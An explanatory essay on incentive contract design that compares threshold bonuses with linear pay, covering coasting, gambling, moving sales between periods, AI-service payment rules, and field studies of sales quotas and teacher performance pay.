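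Only uncertainty among agents worth hiring matters. If costs range from 1 to 100 but only agents with costs just above 1 can do anything valuable, the principal effectively knows the cost of any agent worth hiring, and linear pay can again lead to large losses.

When payments are capped and there are two effort levels, not knowing an agent's ability is no reason to prefer linear pay, because the best threshold is the same whatever the agent's cost of effort. Suppose the budget is 2 and the cost of careful work is spread evenly between 0 and 2 across agents. With a bonus for seven correct items, working carefully raises an agent's expected pay by 1.41, so 71 per cent of agents are careful. With a linear contract, it raises expected pay by 0.6, so only 30 per cent are.

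### A fixed bonus as the safest contract

Worst-case reasoning can also favour a fixed bonus. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose engineers propose new product features. An engineer decides whether to test a feature on users, and testing is costly for both the engineer and the company. The test gives a noisy estimate of the feature's value, and the company launches the feature if the estimate exceeds a set level. It can pay the engineer a fixed bonus for a launch, a share of the feature's long-run value, or both. If the feature turns out to be harmful, the engineer can lose money on the share, but only up to a limit.

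With some probability, the feature has a default value that both sides know. Otherwise, it has an alternative value that only the engineer knows. The company wants the contract that guarantees the largest fraction of the profit it could earn if it also knew the alternative value, whatever that value is.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the default value is zero, a launch bonus alone gives the best guarantee, even though it risks encouraging engineers to test poor features in the hope of a lucky result. As the feature becomes more valuable, the expected bonus rises only because a launch becomes more likely, whereas the expected payment from a share of the value also rises because each launch pays more. The bonus therefore gives the engineer less of the gain from tests that are only just worth running, where the company's fraction is smallest.

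Suppose the feature is worthless half the time, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the company launches if the estimate exceeds 1.96. If a test costs each side 0.245, it is worth running when the feature's value, if it isn't worthless, is at least 1.96. A launch bonus of 0.93 gets the engineer to run exactly these tests and guarantees the company 71 per cent of the profit it could earn with full information. Giving him half the long-run value leads to the same tests but guarantees only 50 per cent.

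The best contract depends on the default. If the default is positive but too low to justify a test by itself, either the bonus alone or the share alone is best. If it is high enough to justify a test, the best contract depends on the limit on the engineer's losses. With a low limit, no combination of bonus and share guarantees a positive fraction. With a moderate limit, the company needs both, and with a high limit, a share is enough. If the engineer's private knowledge could take almost any form, no such contract guarantees a positive fraction for every worthwhile test. The company can still get a guarantee for tests with a sufficiently large expected gain, and the best contract then combines a bonus with a share.

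The launch bonus is a threshold payment, but it avoids the risk of setting the threshold in the wrong place, because the company already knows how noisy its tests are and launches features by a fixed rule. The engineer also decides only whether to run a test, not how hard to work on the feature. The company has no cap on payments, but a fixed bonus would suit a company with one, since a share of long-run value has no upper limit.

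## Results that build up over time: coasting, giving up and gambling

So far the agent in the ten-item example has chosen once between careful and careless work. Many agents see results as they come in and can respond by changing their effort or taking risks. A threshold contract then loses much of its advantage, because it rewards effort only while it is still uncertain whether the agent will reach the threshold.

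### When the agent can see his score

Suppose the agent does the ten items one at a time and learns after each whether he got it right. Being careful costs him 0.1 per item, so being careful on all ten still costs 1. The principal pays him 1.41 if he gets at least seven items right.

If he has seven right after eight items, he has already earned the bonus and will be careless on the last two. If he has three right after eight, he can no longer reach seven and will also be careless. If he has six right after nine, care on the last item raises his chance of the bonus by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.42 to him, more than four times what the care costs him.

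He may ease off before the outcome is certain. With six right after seven items, he needs only one of the last three, so he can risk being careless on the next. With two right after five, he needs all the rest, so he is careless on the next item and starts to take care only if he gets it right by luck. If he always does what is best for him, he is careful on 6.5 items on average and gets about 7 right, compared with 8 for an agent who is careful throughout.

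A linear contract gives him the same incentive whatever his score. With a budget of 3.33, each correct item pays a third, so care raises his average pay by 0.1 per item, which just covers the cost of care. If the principal spends the same 3.33 on a threshold bonus, her best threshold is eight, and he is then careful on only 8.4 items on average.

No rule based on the final score can make the agent careful on every item with a budget below 3.33. He may have any score from 0 to 9 before the last item, and at each score he will be careful only if one more correct item adds at least 1/3 to his pay. Ten such steps add up to 3.33. With a smaller budget, a linear contract gets no care, while a threshold bonus of 1.41 still gets care on about two thirds of the items.

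The principal can avoid most of this problem if she can hide the score. A client who buys a classifier often can, because she holds the test items. The agent may still decide in advance to be careful on only some items, which Cetemen and colleagues call coasting. If the score is hidden and the principal pays 1.41 for seven correct items, he is careful on only eight, because care on the other two would raise his chance of reaching this fairly easy bar too little to be worth the effort. Cetemen and colleagues find that raising an easy bar remedies coasting. If the principal instead pays 1.60 for eight correct items, he is careful on all ten. That is half the budget she would need for full effort if he could see the score.

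### Why steady incentives can be best

Holmström gives the example of a salesperson with a monthly target. If she has already met the target, or the month is nearly over and the target is out of reach, she may hold back sales to get a head start on the next month's bonus. Under a linear scheme she has no reason to do this, because each sale earns her the same amount whenever she makes it.

Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, turned this idea into a theorem. In the simplest version, the agent makes one sale or none in each period, and effort raises the chance of a sale. He sees each result and can adjust his effort in response. The principal pays him at the end and may base the payment on the whole history, including when each sale occurred. The payment can be any amount, positive or negative.

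The agent dislikes risk in a particular way, called constant absolute risk aversion. If he is left with x after subtracting the cost of his effort, he values it at −exp(−r × x), where r measures how much he dislikes risk. Now suppose he has already earned m. Since

−exp(−r × (m + x)) = exp(−r × m) × [−exp(−r × x)],

his earlier earnings multiply the value of every option by the same number. They do not change which option he prefers.

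The rest follows by working backwards from the last period, when the agent faces the same choice whatever has happened before. The same bonus for a sale is therefore best after every history. This makes the second-to-last period look the same after every history too, and so on back to the first. Because the principal wants the same effort throughout, she pays the same bonus for a sale in every period, so total pay is a base wage plus a fixed amount per sale, whenever the sales occur. If there are several kinds of event, such as sales of different products, pay is linear in the number of times each one occurs.

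Holmström and Milgrom also let the periods become very short. Output then follows a random walk with drift: it fluctuates continually, and the agent's effort sets its average rate of growth. At a constant effort e, final output has a normal distribution around e with some variance σ². If the agent receives a share α of output and a base wage β, the contract is worth as much to him as a certain payment of

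αe + β − c(e) − ½ × r × α² × σ².

The last term is the cost to him of bearing risk. He works until the marginal cost of effort equals α, and the best share for the principal is

α = 1 / (1 + r × σ² × c″),

where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. With an effort cost of e²/2 and r equal to 1, the share is a half if the variance is 1 and a quarter if it is 3. Noisier output calls for a weaker incentive, because the agent has to bear more risk for the same share.

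Mirrlees's rare and severe penalty depends on the agent choosing his effort only once. An agent who can watch output as it builds up would slack, and start to work only if output fell towards the penalty threshold. By adjusting his effort, he can produce almost any distribution of final output, much like the agents in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the linear result partly to this freedom, which lets the agent exploit complicated schemes.

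The argument fails if payments are capped or the agent has limited liability, because pay can then no longer be of any size and the periods are no longer alike. Suppose the principal pays a third per correct item but can pay at most 2. After six correct items, the agent has earned the maximum and will coast.

The result also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. If his earnings to date affect how he feels about further risk, the best incentive can change with his history. In *Aggregation and Convexity in the Provision of Dynamic Incentives*, Hemmer (2017) assumes different preferences that keep most of the model's simplicity. He finds that the best contract adds a convex part to the linear one, so pay rises faster at higher output.

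### Gambling to reach the bar

An agent who sees that he will fall just short can also take a risk. Suppose a fund manager earns a bonus for a return of 7 per cent and has made 6 per cent with a month to go. He could make a bet that gains one percentage point six times in seven and loses six points otherwise. The bet leaves his average return unchanged but raises his chance of the bonus from zero to 86 per cent.

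In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) study what the principal should do about this. Their agent chooses his effort, sees a provisional result, and can then add any amount of risk that leaves the average result unchanged. For example, executives who expect to miss an earnings target may cut maintenance, which raises this quarter's profit but makes a disaster more likely.

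If the agent can gamble at no cost after a provisional result of x, he will choose the bet with the highest average pay among those with an average result of x. Under a threshold contract that pays B for a result of 7 or more, he can turn a result of 3 into a three-in-seven chance of 7, and a result of 6 into a six-in-seven chance. His average pay is therefore B × x/7 for x up to 7 and B above that, the same as under a linear contract that stops rising at 7.

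The same reasoning applies wherever pay jumps or rises at an increasing rate. The agent can gamble between the two ends of that stretch, which makes expected pay follow the straight line joining them, so the principal does at least as well by offering that line herself. She therefore needs to consider only contracts whose slope never increases as the result improves.

The next table shows the effect on the ten-item example. The agent again chooses once between careful and careless work, but after seeing a provisional score, he can now exchange it for any gamble whose average is that score.

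| Contract | Budget without gambling | Budget with gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Full payment from 7 | 1.41 | 3.67 |
| Full payment from 9 | 2.74 | 3.11 |
| Linear | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Gambling more than doubles the budget needed for a bonus at seven correct items, because a careless agent with a score of 5 now has a good chance of earning it. Gambling does not affect the linear contract, because a bet leaves the agent's average pay unchanged. The smallest budget that works is 3.11. The principal can use it either as a bonus for nine correct items or as a payment that rises evenly with each correct item up to nine, since both now give the agent the same average pay.

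Barron and colleagues prove that a linear contract is optimal for a principal who wants profit and has no cap on payments, when the agent is risk-neutral and cannot pay fines. Because the agent can gamble, the principal cannot concentrate pay on the highest results, and a straight line is the steepest reward she can offer for them. A contract that flattens out is worse than a line with the same payment for the lowest result and the same average pay. The line pays less for low results and more for high ones, so under MLRP it gives a stronger incentive.

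The possibility of disaster makes this contract expensive. Its payments have to start rising from the worst result the agent could gamble on, so the larger the loss he can risk, the more he earns after an ordinary result. Barron and colleagues show that, as the worst possible result gets worse without limit, the effort the principal chooses to pay for falls to zero.

If gambling costs the agent more the wider he spreads the possible results, the principal can let pay rise at an increasing rate, as long as the extra pay from a bet does not exceed its cost. If the agent dislikes risk, she can also let pay flatten out at high results, because he needs no further discouragement from gambling there.

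Moving results from one period to another works like gambling. Suppose a salesperson makes six sales a month on average and earns a bonus in any month with twelve. By holding back sales, he can make none in one month and twelve in the next, and collect the bonus in half the months. That share corresponds to the probability of winning a gamble. Barron and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent if the principal uses the same contract in every period and neither side minds waiting, so linear pay is again optimal.

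These results matter less if the agent cannot see a provisional result or has no way to add risk, as when a provider delivers a classifier for a hidden test. A fund manager can do both.

### A review partway through

The principal can also use intermediate results. Cetemen and colleagues ask when she should review the work before it is finished. Their agent decides whether to work or shirk until the review, learns the result, and decides again for the rest of the project. Neither side sees output at any other time, so the agent can react to his progress only at the review.

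They show that the best review has at most four outcomes. The table lists these outcomes for the earlier example, in which working throughout costs the agent 0.9 and raises average output from 0 to 1.5. The cap on payment is 2, just above the 1.96 that a single final assessment requires, and the best time for the review is 73 per cent of the way through. The numbers follow from the paper's formulas. The agent's gain is what he can expect from the review onwards, after the cost of any further effort.

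| Result at the review | What happens | How often, if he has worked | Agent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | The project stops and he gets nothing | 26% | 0 |
| Fair | He continues with a hard final bar | 27% | 0.12 |
| Good | He continues with an easy final bar | 17% | 1.63 |
| Outstanding | The project stops and he gets the full 2 | 31% | 2 |

An agent who works until the review can expect to gain about 0.92, and one who shirks can expect 0.27. The difference, 0.65, just covers the cost of working until then. An agent who continues and works has a 19 per cent chance of clearing the hard bar and a 94 per cent chance of clearing the easy one.

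In the last outcome, the principal stops an agent who is doing very well. She cannot pay him more than 2, so the only further reward she can offer is to release him from the remaining work. She loses some output by doing this, and does it only when the cap makes other rewards scarce.

The review helps because it lets her use the same money to motivate effort in both parts of the project. She has to leave the agent some gain anyway to get effort in the second part. If she offers the easy bar only after a good review, that gain also rewards earlier work. In the example, this raises her profit from 0.195 to 0.239, or by 23 per cent.

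A review can make full effort possible when the cap is slightly too low for a single assessment. A project half as long would need a cap of only 1.34, because the cost of effort halves but the total variation distance between work and shirking falls by only about a quarter. Two separate bonuses of 1.34 would exceed the cap, so the principal still has to reward the first part through the terms for the second.

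With a cap of 5 instead of 2, a review at any date would lower her profit, because a single final bonus then leaves the agent little rent and a review would only make her judge him on shorter records. Even under a tight cap, very early reviews do not help, because they reveal too little about effort. Cetemen and colleagues conclude that short probation periods must serve other purposes, such as finding out whether someone suits the job. Their model fits careers in which pay varies little but prospects vary a lot, such as those of academics before tenure or lawyers before partnership.

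### A client who can leave at any time

Some contracts have no agreed end. A firm that subscribes to an AI service can cancel at any time, often because of the results it has seen. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this freedom to cancel can make two natural payment rules fail. In the paper's simplest setting, each task passes or fails. The provider can secretly use a good model, which costs c_H per task and passes with probability p, or a cheap one, which costs c_L and passes with the lower probability q. The firm pays when it cancels.

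Suppose she pays R for each pass and leaves after the first one. The provider then gets exactly R whichever model it uses. It needs 1/p tasks on average to get a pass with the good model and 1/q with the cheap one, so its average profit is

R − c_H/p with the good model, and R − c_L/q with the cheap one.

It prefers the cheap model whenever the ratio of costs exceeds the ratio of success rates. A larger R does not help, because it appears in both expressions. In an example from Velasevic and colleagues, the better of two Claude models from 2025 succeeded 1.22 times as often on a set of programming tasks but cost 3.36 times as much.

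Suppose instead the client pays only for a perfect record, the scheme with the lowest average cost when the number of tasks is fixed. If she leaves after the first failure, the record always contains a failure, so she never pays and the provider again uses the cheap model.

Limiting the number of tasks does not solve the problem. Suppose there are at most two tasks, the good model passes each one three quarters of the time at a cost of 1, and the cheap model passes a quarter of the time at no cost. If the client always left after one task, paying 2 for a pass would be enough to get the provider to use the good model. If she always stayed for two, paying 4 for passing both would be enough. But if she leaves after a pass on the first task and otherwise stays for the second, the provider earns 0.25 on average with the good model and 0.50 with the cheap one.

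The min-budget contract that works for every exit rule depends on the likelihood ratio of the results so far, which is how many times more likely those results are with the cheap model than with the good one. If this ratio is at most 1 when the client leaves, she pays a fixed sum B, and otherwise she pays nothing. In the example with two tasks, she pays 4 if there are at least as many passes as failures. With the exit rule under which the previous contract failed, the provider now earns 2.50 with the good model and 1.75 with the cheap one.

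One rule can cover every way of leaving because the client decides on the basis of results she has seen. A given record leads her to the same decision whichever model produced it, so the exit rule does not change the likelihood ratio of that record. For each exit rule, the earlier result for two effort levels therefore applies. Only the necessary budget differs between exit rules, and she needs the largest,

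B = the maximum, over all exit rules, of (extra cost of the good model) / (total variation distance between the records at exit).

When tasks are independent, this is a threshold contract in which the required number of correct results rises with the number of tasks. With the success rates from the ten-item example, the client pays if at least about 66 per cent of the results so far are correct, whether she leaves after five items or fifty.

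A provider that uses the good model may still have bad luck, particularly if the client leaves early. The client can protect it by refusing payment only when the record is more than twenty times as likely with the cheap model as with the good one. The provider then goes unpaid at most 5 per cent of the time, however the client decides when to leave, but this protection requires a larger budget.

The contract here deters only one alternative, which is using the cheap model for every task. In the researchers' data, a contract designed against one Claude model also deterred every other Claude model on the leaderboard, but each of these alternatives used a single model throughout. A provider that tracks its results can instead switch models partway. In the example with two tasks, a pass on the first guarantees the payment of 4, because even a failure on the second leaves as many passes as failures.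 The provider would therefore use the good model for the first task and, if it passed, the cheap one for the second.

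## What field studies show about bonuses and commissions

Most large firms pay their sales staff at least partly through quotas, which are thresholds for a quarter's or a year's sales. *Bonuses Versus Commissions* (Kishore, Rao and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1998 survey in which 95 per cent of Fortune 500 firms used quotas, while *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* (Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir, 2013) cites the same survey for a figure of about three quarters. Salespeople can usually see how close they are to a quota, so they can coast, give up or move sales between periods. Economists have used firms' records to find out how often they do so and what it costs. Lazear's study of Safelite and Shearer's study of tree planters compared piece rates with fixed wages, so they don't address this question.

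### Moving sales between periods

Oyer (1998) looked for the effects of sales quotas on firms' revenue across many industries. According to Steenburgh's (2008) summary, revenue tends to rise in the last quarter of a firm's fiscal year and dip in the first quarter of the next. Firms end their fiscal years in different months, so the seasons do not fully explain this pattern. Oyer concluded that salespeople time orders to suit their quotas, and that the harm from this outweighs the benefit of quotas.

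But company totals cannot show why sales rise at the end of the year. Salespeople may work harder as the deadline approaches, or they may persuade customers to order in December instead of January, which gains the firm nothing. Chung and colleagues report that Steenburgh used records of individual salespeople and found that the revenue from extra effort outweighed the losses from shifted orders. He also showed that an analysis of totals might have led to the opposite conclusion.

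*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) shows that the timing of deals was expensive for a leading seller of business software, where salespeople's commission rate rose with their sales. This accelerating scale gives people a reason to concentrate sales in one period, much as a single threshold would. The blog post *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019) describes a typical scale, with a rate of 2 per cent for sales of $100,000, 5 per cent for $500,000, 8 per cent for $1 million and up to 25 per cent for $8 million. If each rate applies to all of a quarter's sales, two deals of $500,000 earn a salesperson $50,000 in separate quarters and $80,000 in the same one. The salesperson can therefore gain by offering a customer a discount to sign in the right quarter, because the firm bears most of the discount's cost.

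*The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) explains how Larkin measured what a firm lost when salespeople timed deals to raise their own pay. The data covered nearly 8,000 deals, worth about $350,000 on average, by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned if it had closed a quarter earlier or later. He then estimated how much extra discount salespeople gave to close deals in the quarter that paid them best. These discounts cost the firm 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue.

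A reader with 25 years in the industry replied to Kwak that end-of-quarter discounts come mainly from executives, who have to approve them and are chasing quarterly results. But that pressure affects the whole sales force at once, whereas Larkin related discounts to what each salesperson stood to gain. A more important limitation is that Larkin did not compare the scale with another way of paying. The 6 to 8 per cent is the cost of timing alone, and Kwak notes that the scale may also make people work hard enough to justify that cost.

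Kishore and colleagues suggest that Steenburgh found little timing of sales because he studied office equipment, where orders are large and slow to negotiate. Larkin's software deals were also large, so order size cannot be the whole explanation. The firm that Chung and colleagues studied, which also sold office products, monitored its staff closely to stop them from shifting sales between periods. The software salespeople could change when a deal closed by cutting its price, and this may have mattered more than the size of the deal.

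Sales managers often set quotas for their staff, and having quotas of their own can also affect how they do it. A manager just short of a quota has a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and lower their targets. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2013) uses pay records from 244 firms to estimate that this motive explains 13 to 15 per cent of the decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas.

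Even the timing of a bonus can affect sales. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce describes a trial at 294 car dealerships, which randomly varied whether dealers received their sales bonuses in advance or afterwards. Dealers paid in advance had to return the money if they missed the target. Paying in advance reduced sales by 5 per cent, costing $45 million in revenue over four months, although behavioural economists had expected the fear of losing the money to raise sales. Pierce attributes the fall to a stronger incentive to game the target. The trial held the size of the bonuses fixed, so it is good evidence about when to pay a bonus, though it did not compare bonuses with commissions.

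### Removing quotas and a ceiling

A contact lens manufacturer paid its sales staff commission only on sales between a quota and a ceiling. It also based each person's future quota on past sales, so selling a lot in one period led to a harder target later, which economists call ratcheting. Misra and Nair (2011) used the firm's records to model how each salesperson responded to these rules, and predicted that the firm would earn more without quotas.

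The firm introduced a new plan at the start of 2009, and revenue rose by 9 per cent, or about $1 million a month. Rigoglioso (2011) reports that under the old plan people could gain by saving sales or effort for the next period, like the salesperson with a monthly target in Holmström's example. The sales staff liked the new plan. According to Chicago Booth, the firm made some changes to the researchers' proposal before adopting it.

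The 9 per cent reflects everything that changed in 2009. That was a recession year, so other influences probably lowered sales. It is harder to tell which part of the new plan helped. Chung and colleagues blame the old plan's poor results on the ceiling, which gave the best salespeople no reason to continue, and on ratcheting, which penalised success. A firm could remove both and still pay a bonus for reaching a threshold. The old plan paid no fixed bonus, so the study cannot show how such a bonus compares with a commission. Nair and Misra told Rigoglioso that abolishing quotas may not suit every company.

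### Replacing a bonus with a commission

Kishore and colleagues compared bonuses and commissions more directly. They persuaded a pharmaceutical firm in an emerging economy to replace its quarterly bonus with a commission, and studied 458 sales territories for 18 months before and 18 months after the change in October 2008. The old bonus was worth about 2.5 per cent of the quota. The new commission was 8.33 per cent of all sales above a starting point set at 70 per cent of what the old quota would have been. The table shows incentive pay under each plan for a territory with an old quota of 100.

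| Sales | Bonus plan | Commission plan |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 120 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

The researchers estimate that the commission raised sales per person by about 24 per cent. Quit rates hardly changed, so the gain did not come from hiring better workers, which explained part of the gain at Safelite.

However, the size of the gain is uncertain. Before any adjustments, quarterly sales per person rose by only 10 per cent, and the country's drug market had been growing at double-digit rates. Every territory changed plans in the same month, so no group stayed on the old plan for comparison. The researchers had avoided a control group because they worried that people would behave differently if they knew about the comparison. They adjusted for differences between months, territories, quotas and team sizes, but the switch itself had lowered the quotas,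 and leaving quotas out of the calculation more than doubles the estimate.

The commission also cost more. Average incentive pay rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, although it was still only about 1.2 per cent of sales. A comparison at equal cost would have required a larger bonus or a smaller commission.

The old quota was probably too high for many people, since only 14 per cent of salespeople met it in a typical quarter. The estimated gain from the commission was 42 per cent for territories near the bottom of the productivity range and 20 per cent for those near the top. These gains are relevant to capped pay because salespeople who sell no more than their old quota never earn more from the commission than the old bonus paid for meeting it. If weaker territories mostly stayed below the old quota, much of their improvement came without any payment larger than that bonus. In theory, too,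 pay that rises steadily with sales can work better than a bonus for reaching a threshold that most people expect to miss. But the firm did not try a lower threshold, which might have worked as well as the commission.

#### Timing

To check whether salespeople moved sales from one quarter to the next, the researchers compared sales in the last month of each quarter with sales in the following month. Sales in that following month should return to normal if people only slacken at the end of a quarter, but rise above normal if they hold back orders.

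Under the bonus, teams that had met the quarterly quota after two months sold about 34 per cent less than usual in the third month and 36 per cent more in the month after. Teams that had reached less than a third of the quota sold 27 per cent less and then 18 per cent more. Both groups seem to have delayed orders until the next quarter. Teams that had reached between one and two thirds of the quota sold slightly more in the third month and then 11 per cent less, which suggests that they brought orders forward.

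Under the commission, teams that had passed the starting point early sold 32 per cent more in the last month, and their sales did not slump afterwards. There was little sign that teams timed their sales, however far they were from the starting point. These comparisons are more convincing than the overall figure of 24 per cent, because a growing market would not produce a fall and a rebound that depend on how close a team is to its quota.

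#### Unpaid visits

The salespeople visited both pharmacies and doctors. Pharmacy visits could lead to immediate orders, which counted towards incentive pay. Doctor visits built demand for the firm's drugs over time but had no measurable effect on current sales, so the firm required a minimum of about 7.5 doctor visits a day.

After the switch, visits to doctors fell from an average of 10.1 to 7.9 a day, while visits to pharmacies rose from 4.9 to 6.7. The next table shows what salespeople who reached their target did before and after reaching it.

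| Daily visits | Bonus, before | Bonus, after | Commission, before | Commission, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 8.0 | 13.0 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Pharmacies | 6.3 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 8.5 |

Once salespeople had earned the bonus, they gained nothing from another pharmacy order that quarter and spent more time with doctors. Under the commission, another order still paid, so they spent more time with pharmacies. Rewarding one task can lead people to neglect another, as when a teacher neglects curiosity to prepare pupils for tests, but here a threshold eases the problem. If an agent has other work to do, the time after he reaches the threshold can be useful, even though it looks wasted in a model with one task.

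The visits are self-reported, though managers checked some by contacting doctors and pharmacies. Eighteen months may also be too short to show the harm from neglecting doctors. If their prescriptions fall later, the early gain in sales overstates the benefit of the commission.

### Bonuses that keep people on track

Chung and colleagues view bonuses more favourably. They studied 348 salespeople who sold durable office products for a Fortune 500 firm between 1999 and 2001. Salaries averaged $3,585 a month, and each salesperson also received a commission of 1.5 per cent. The firm paid a $1,500 bonus for each quota met in the first three quarters and $4,000 for meeting the annual quota. It also paid an extra 3 per cent on sales above the annual quota, with no ceiling.

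A numerical example in the paper shows why adding a bonus to a commission might help. Suppose sales equal effort, and an effort of e costs the salesperson e². A commission of 10 per unit leads to an effort of 5. If the firm adds a bonus of 30 for selling 10 units, the salesperson chooses an effort of 10, and the firm pays 130 in total. With commission alone, the firm would have to pay 20 per unit, or 200 in total, to get the same effort. The example leaves out luck, so the salesperson can hit the target exactly.

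Because the firm did not change its plan during the study, the researchers estimated how effort varied with a salesperson's distance from the quota and used the results to simulate other plans. In these simulations, the existing plan earned 4 per cent more revenue than a pure commission with the same total pay. It earned 20.8 per cent more than a plan that kept only the salary and the 1.5 per cent commission, but it also paid out more.

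Removing the quarterly bonuses reduced simulated revenue by 5 per cent, mostly because the least productive salespeople did less. Without an early target, they fell so far behind that the annual quota was out of reach by December. The quarterly bonuses helped them stay on track for the annual quota, much as frequent tests help weaker students prepare for a final exam.

The extra commission above the annual quota mattered most for the best salespeople. In a simulation, removing it reduced revenue by 17 per cent in the most productive group and 7 per cent in the least productive. Overall, revenue fell by 13.3 per cent and profit by about 2 per cent. The commission gave people who had met the quota a reason to keep selling, and the data show little slackening among them. People far below the quota gave up towards the end of the year.

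The 4 per cent advantage is small given that it depends on a model of effort nobody observed. To separate effort from seasonal demand, for example, the researchers used the sales of outside representatives who worked on commission alone, and a modest error in this adjustment could change the comparison. The simulations are more useful for showing why combining bonuses with extra commission might work. The bonuses motivate people before they reach the quota, and the extra commission motivates them afterwards. The firm also avoided ratcheting by basing quotas on group performance, which may help explain why quotas worked better there than at the contact lens manufacturer.

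People may also care about reaching a target for its own sake. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied small retail sales teams that received a fixed bonus and a commission whose rate jumped at several levels of sales. They found that teams' sales clustered at these levels, although a team that cared only about money would have no reason to stop where the next sale pays more than the last. They conclude that the teams treated the levels as symbolic rewards. If so, a threshold can motivate people beyond the money attached to it, an effect that the models in earlier sections leave out.

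### Paying teachers for levels or for ranks

*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) compared two kinds of bonus in 180 Tanzanian primary schools, with 60 schools randomly assigned to each kind and 60 to no bonus. Each scheme had a budget of about $3 per pupil, and the average bonus was about 3.5 per cent of a teacher's annual salary.

The first scheme, Levels, paid teachers for each skill that each pupil mastered. It had many thresholds, from recognising numbers to multiplication, so that teachers would not concentrate on the few pupils close to a single pass mark. Each skill had its own budget, shared equally among all passes. If the budget was $1,000 and 250 pupils passed, a teacher earned $4 per pass. Harder skills paid more because fewer pupils passed them. In the first year, a teacher earned $0.33 for a third-grade pupil who could add,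 and another $1.74 if the pupil could also multiply.

The second scheme, Pay for Percentile, grouped pupils with similar earlier scores and ranked them within each group at the end of the year. In each subject, the teacher earned $1.77 for a pupil in the top 1 per cent, $0.89 for a pupil in the middle, and nothing for a pupil in the bottom 1 per cent.

Pay for Percentile differs from an ordinary linear contract because pay is linear in a pupil's rank rather than marks. The reward for an extra mark therefore depends on how many other pupils it moves the pupil past, and if every pupil in a group improves equally, no teacher earns more. Levels differs from a single-threshold contract because a teacher with a large class receives many small bonuses and can raise the total gradually. The trial therefore compares fixed standards with competition more than it compares thresholds with linear pay.

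The researchers' simulations predicted that teachers would put in more effort under Pay for Percentile, the competitive scheme, because grouping pupils by ability gives teachers a reason to help all of them. The table shows the gains, in standard deviations, in combined maths and Kiswahili scores after two years, compared with schools without bonuses.

| Test | Levels | Pay for Percentile | Difference |
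|---|---|---|---|
| The test that decided the bonuses | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| A separate test with no money at stake | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Levels did at least as well as Pay for Percentile, but the evidence that it did better is weak. If the two schemes were equally good, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about one time in ten on the first test and about one time in four on the second. Teachers also persuaded more pupils to take the test that decided their bonuses, by 5 percentage points under Levels and 3 under Pay for Percentile, so the gains on that test are less certain.

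Pupils with low and high starting scores gained similar amounts under both schemes, so multiple thresholds seem to have avoided the usual problem of teachers neglecting some pupils. Science scores did not fall, even though teachers earned nothing for them. Science may have differed from the neglected doctor visits because children who read better also learn more science.

Mbiti and colleagues suggest that teachers found it easier to act on clear targets linked to the curriculum. Teachers in the competition expected bonuses 18 per cent lower than teachers under Levels did, even though the budgets were equal. Levels was also cheaper to run, because it needed only one test a year and no record of each pupil's earlier scores. In a later phase of the programme, Schipper, Mbiti and Romero (2022) found substantial gains in reading and arithmetic at a lower cost, again with no consistent difference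 between weaker and stronger pupils.

Pay for Percentile raised maths scores in Chinese schools more than competitions based on final scores or on improvement did, but in Uganda only schools with textbooks benefited. Rewarding teachers for what pupils learn can achieve little where teachers lack the resources to improve it.

### Did any study hold the largest payment fixed?

These studies support several of the theory's secondary predictions. People ease off after reaching a threshold and give up when it is out of reach, as the pharmaceutical teams did. They move results between periods when pay rises faster at higher sales, as the software salespeople did. They also shift effort from unpaid to paid tasks. A threshold that only 14 per cent reach seems to motivate many people poorly.

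None of the comparisons held the largest payment to each person fixed, so none tests the main result for two effort levels, that the best threshold contract never needs a larger budget than a linear one. Misra and Nair recommended pay without a cap. The pharmaceutical plans paid the same only at the old quota, and the commission had no cap. Chung and colleagues equalised total pay in one simulation, but neither plan had a cap.

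The Tanzanian trial comes closest in one respect, because both schemes divided a fixed sum among teachers, so the sponsor knew in advance the most it could spend. The sum per pupil was the same under both schemes, but in third-grade maths in the first year, the most a teacher could earn from a single pupil was $3.36 under Levels, for a pupil who mastered all four skills, and $1.77 under Pay for Percentile.

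Most of the people in these studies could also watch their results build up, which in theory weakens a threshold. A direct test would have to hide the score and make the largest possible payment the same under both schemes. For example, an employer could randomly offer some workers $2 if at least seven of ten hidden checks are correct, and offer others 20 cents for each correct check. In theory, the first offer should lead to more careful work if the employer sets the threshold at the right level.
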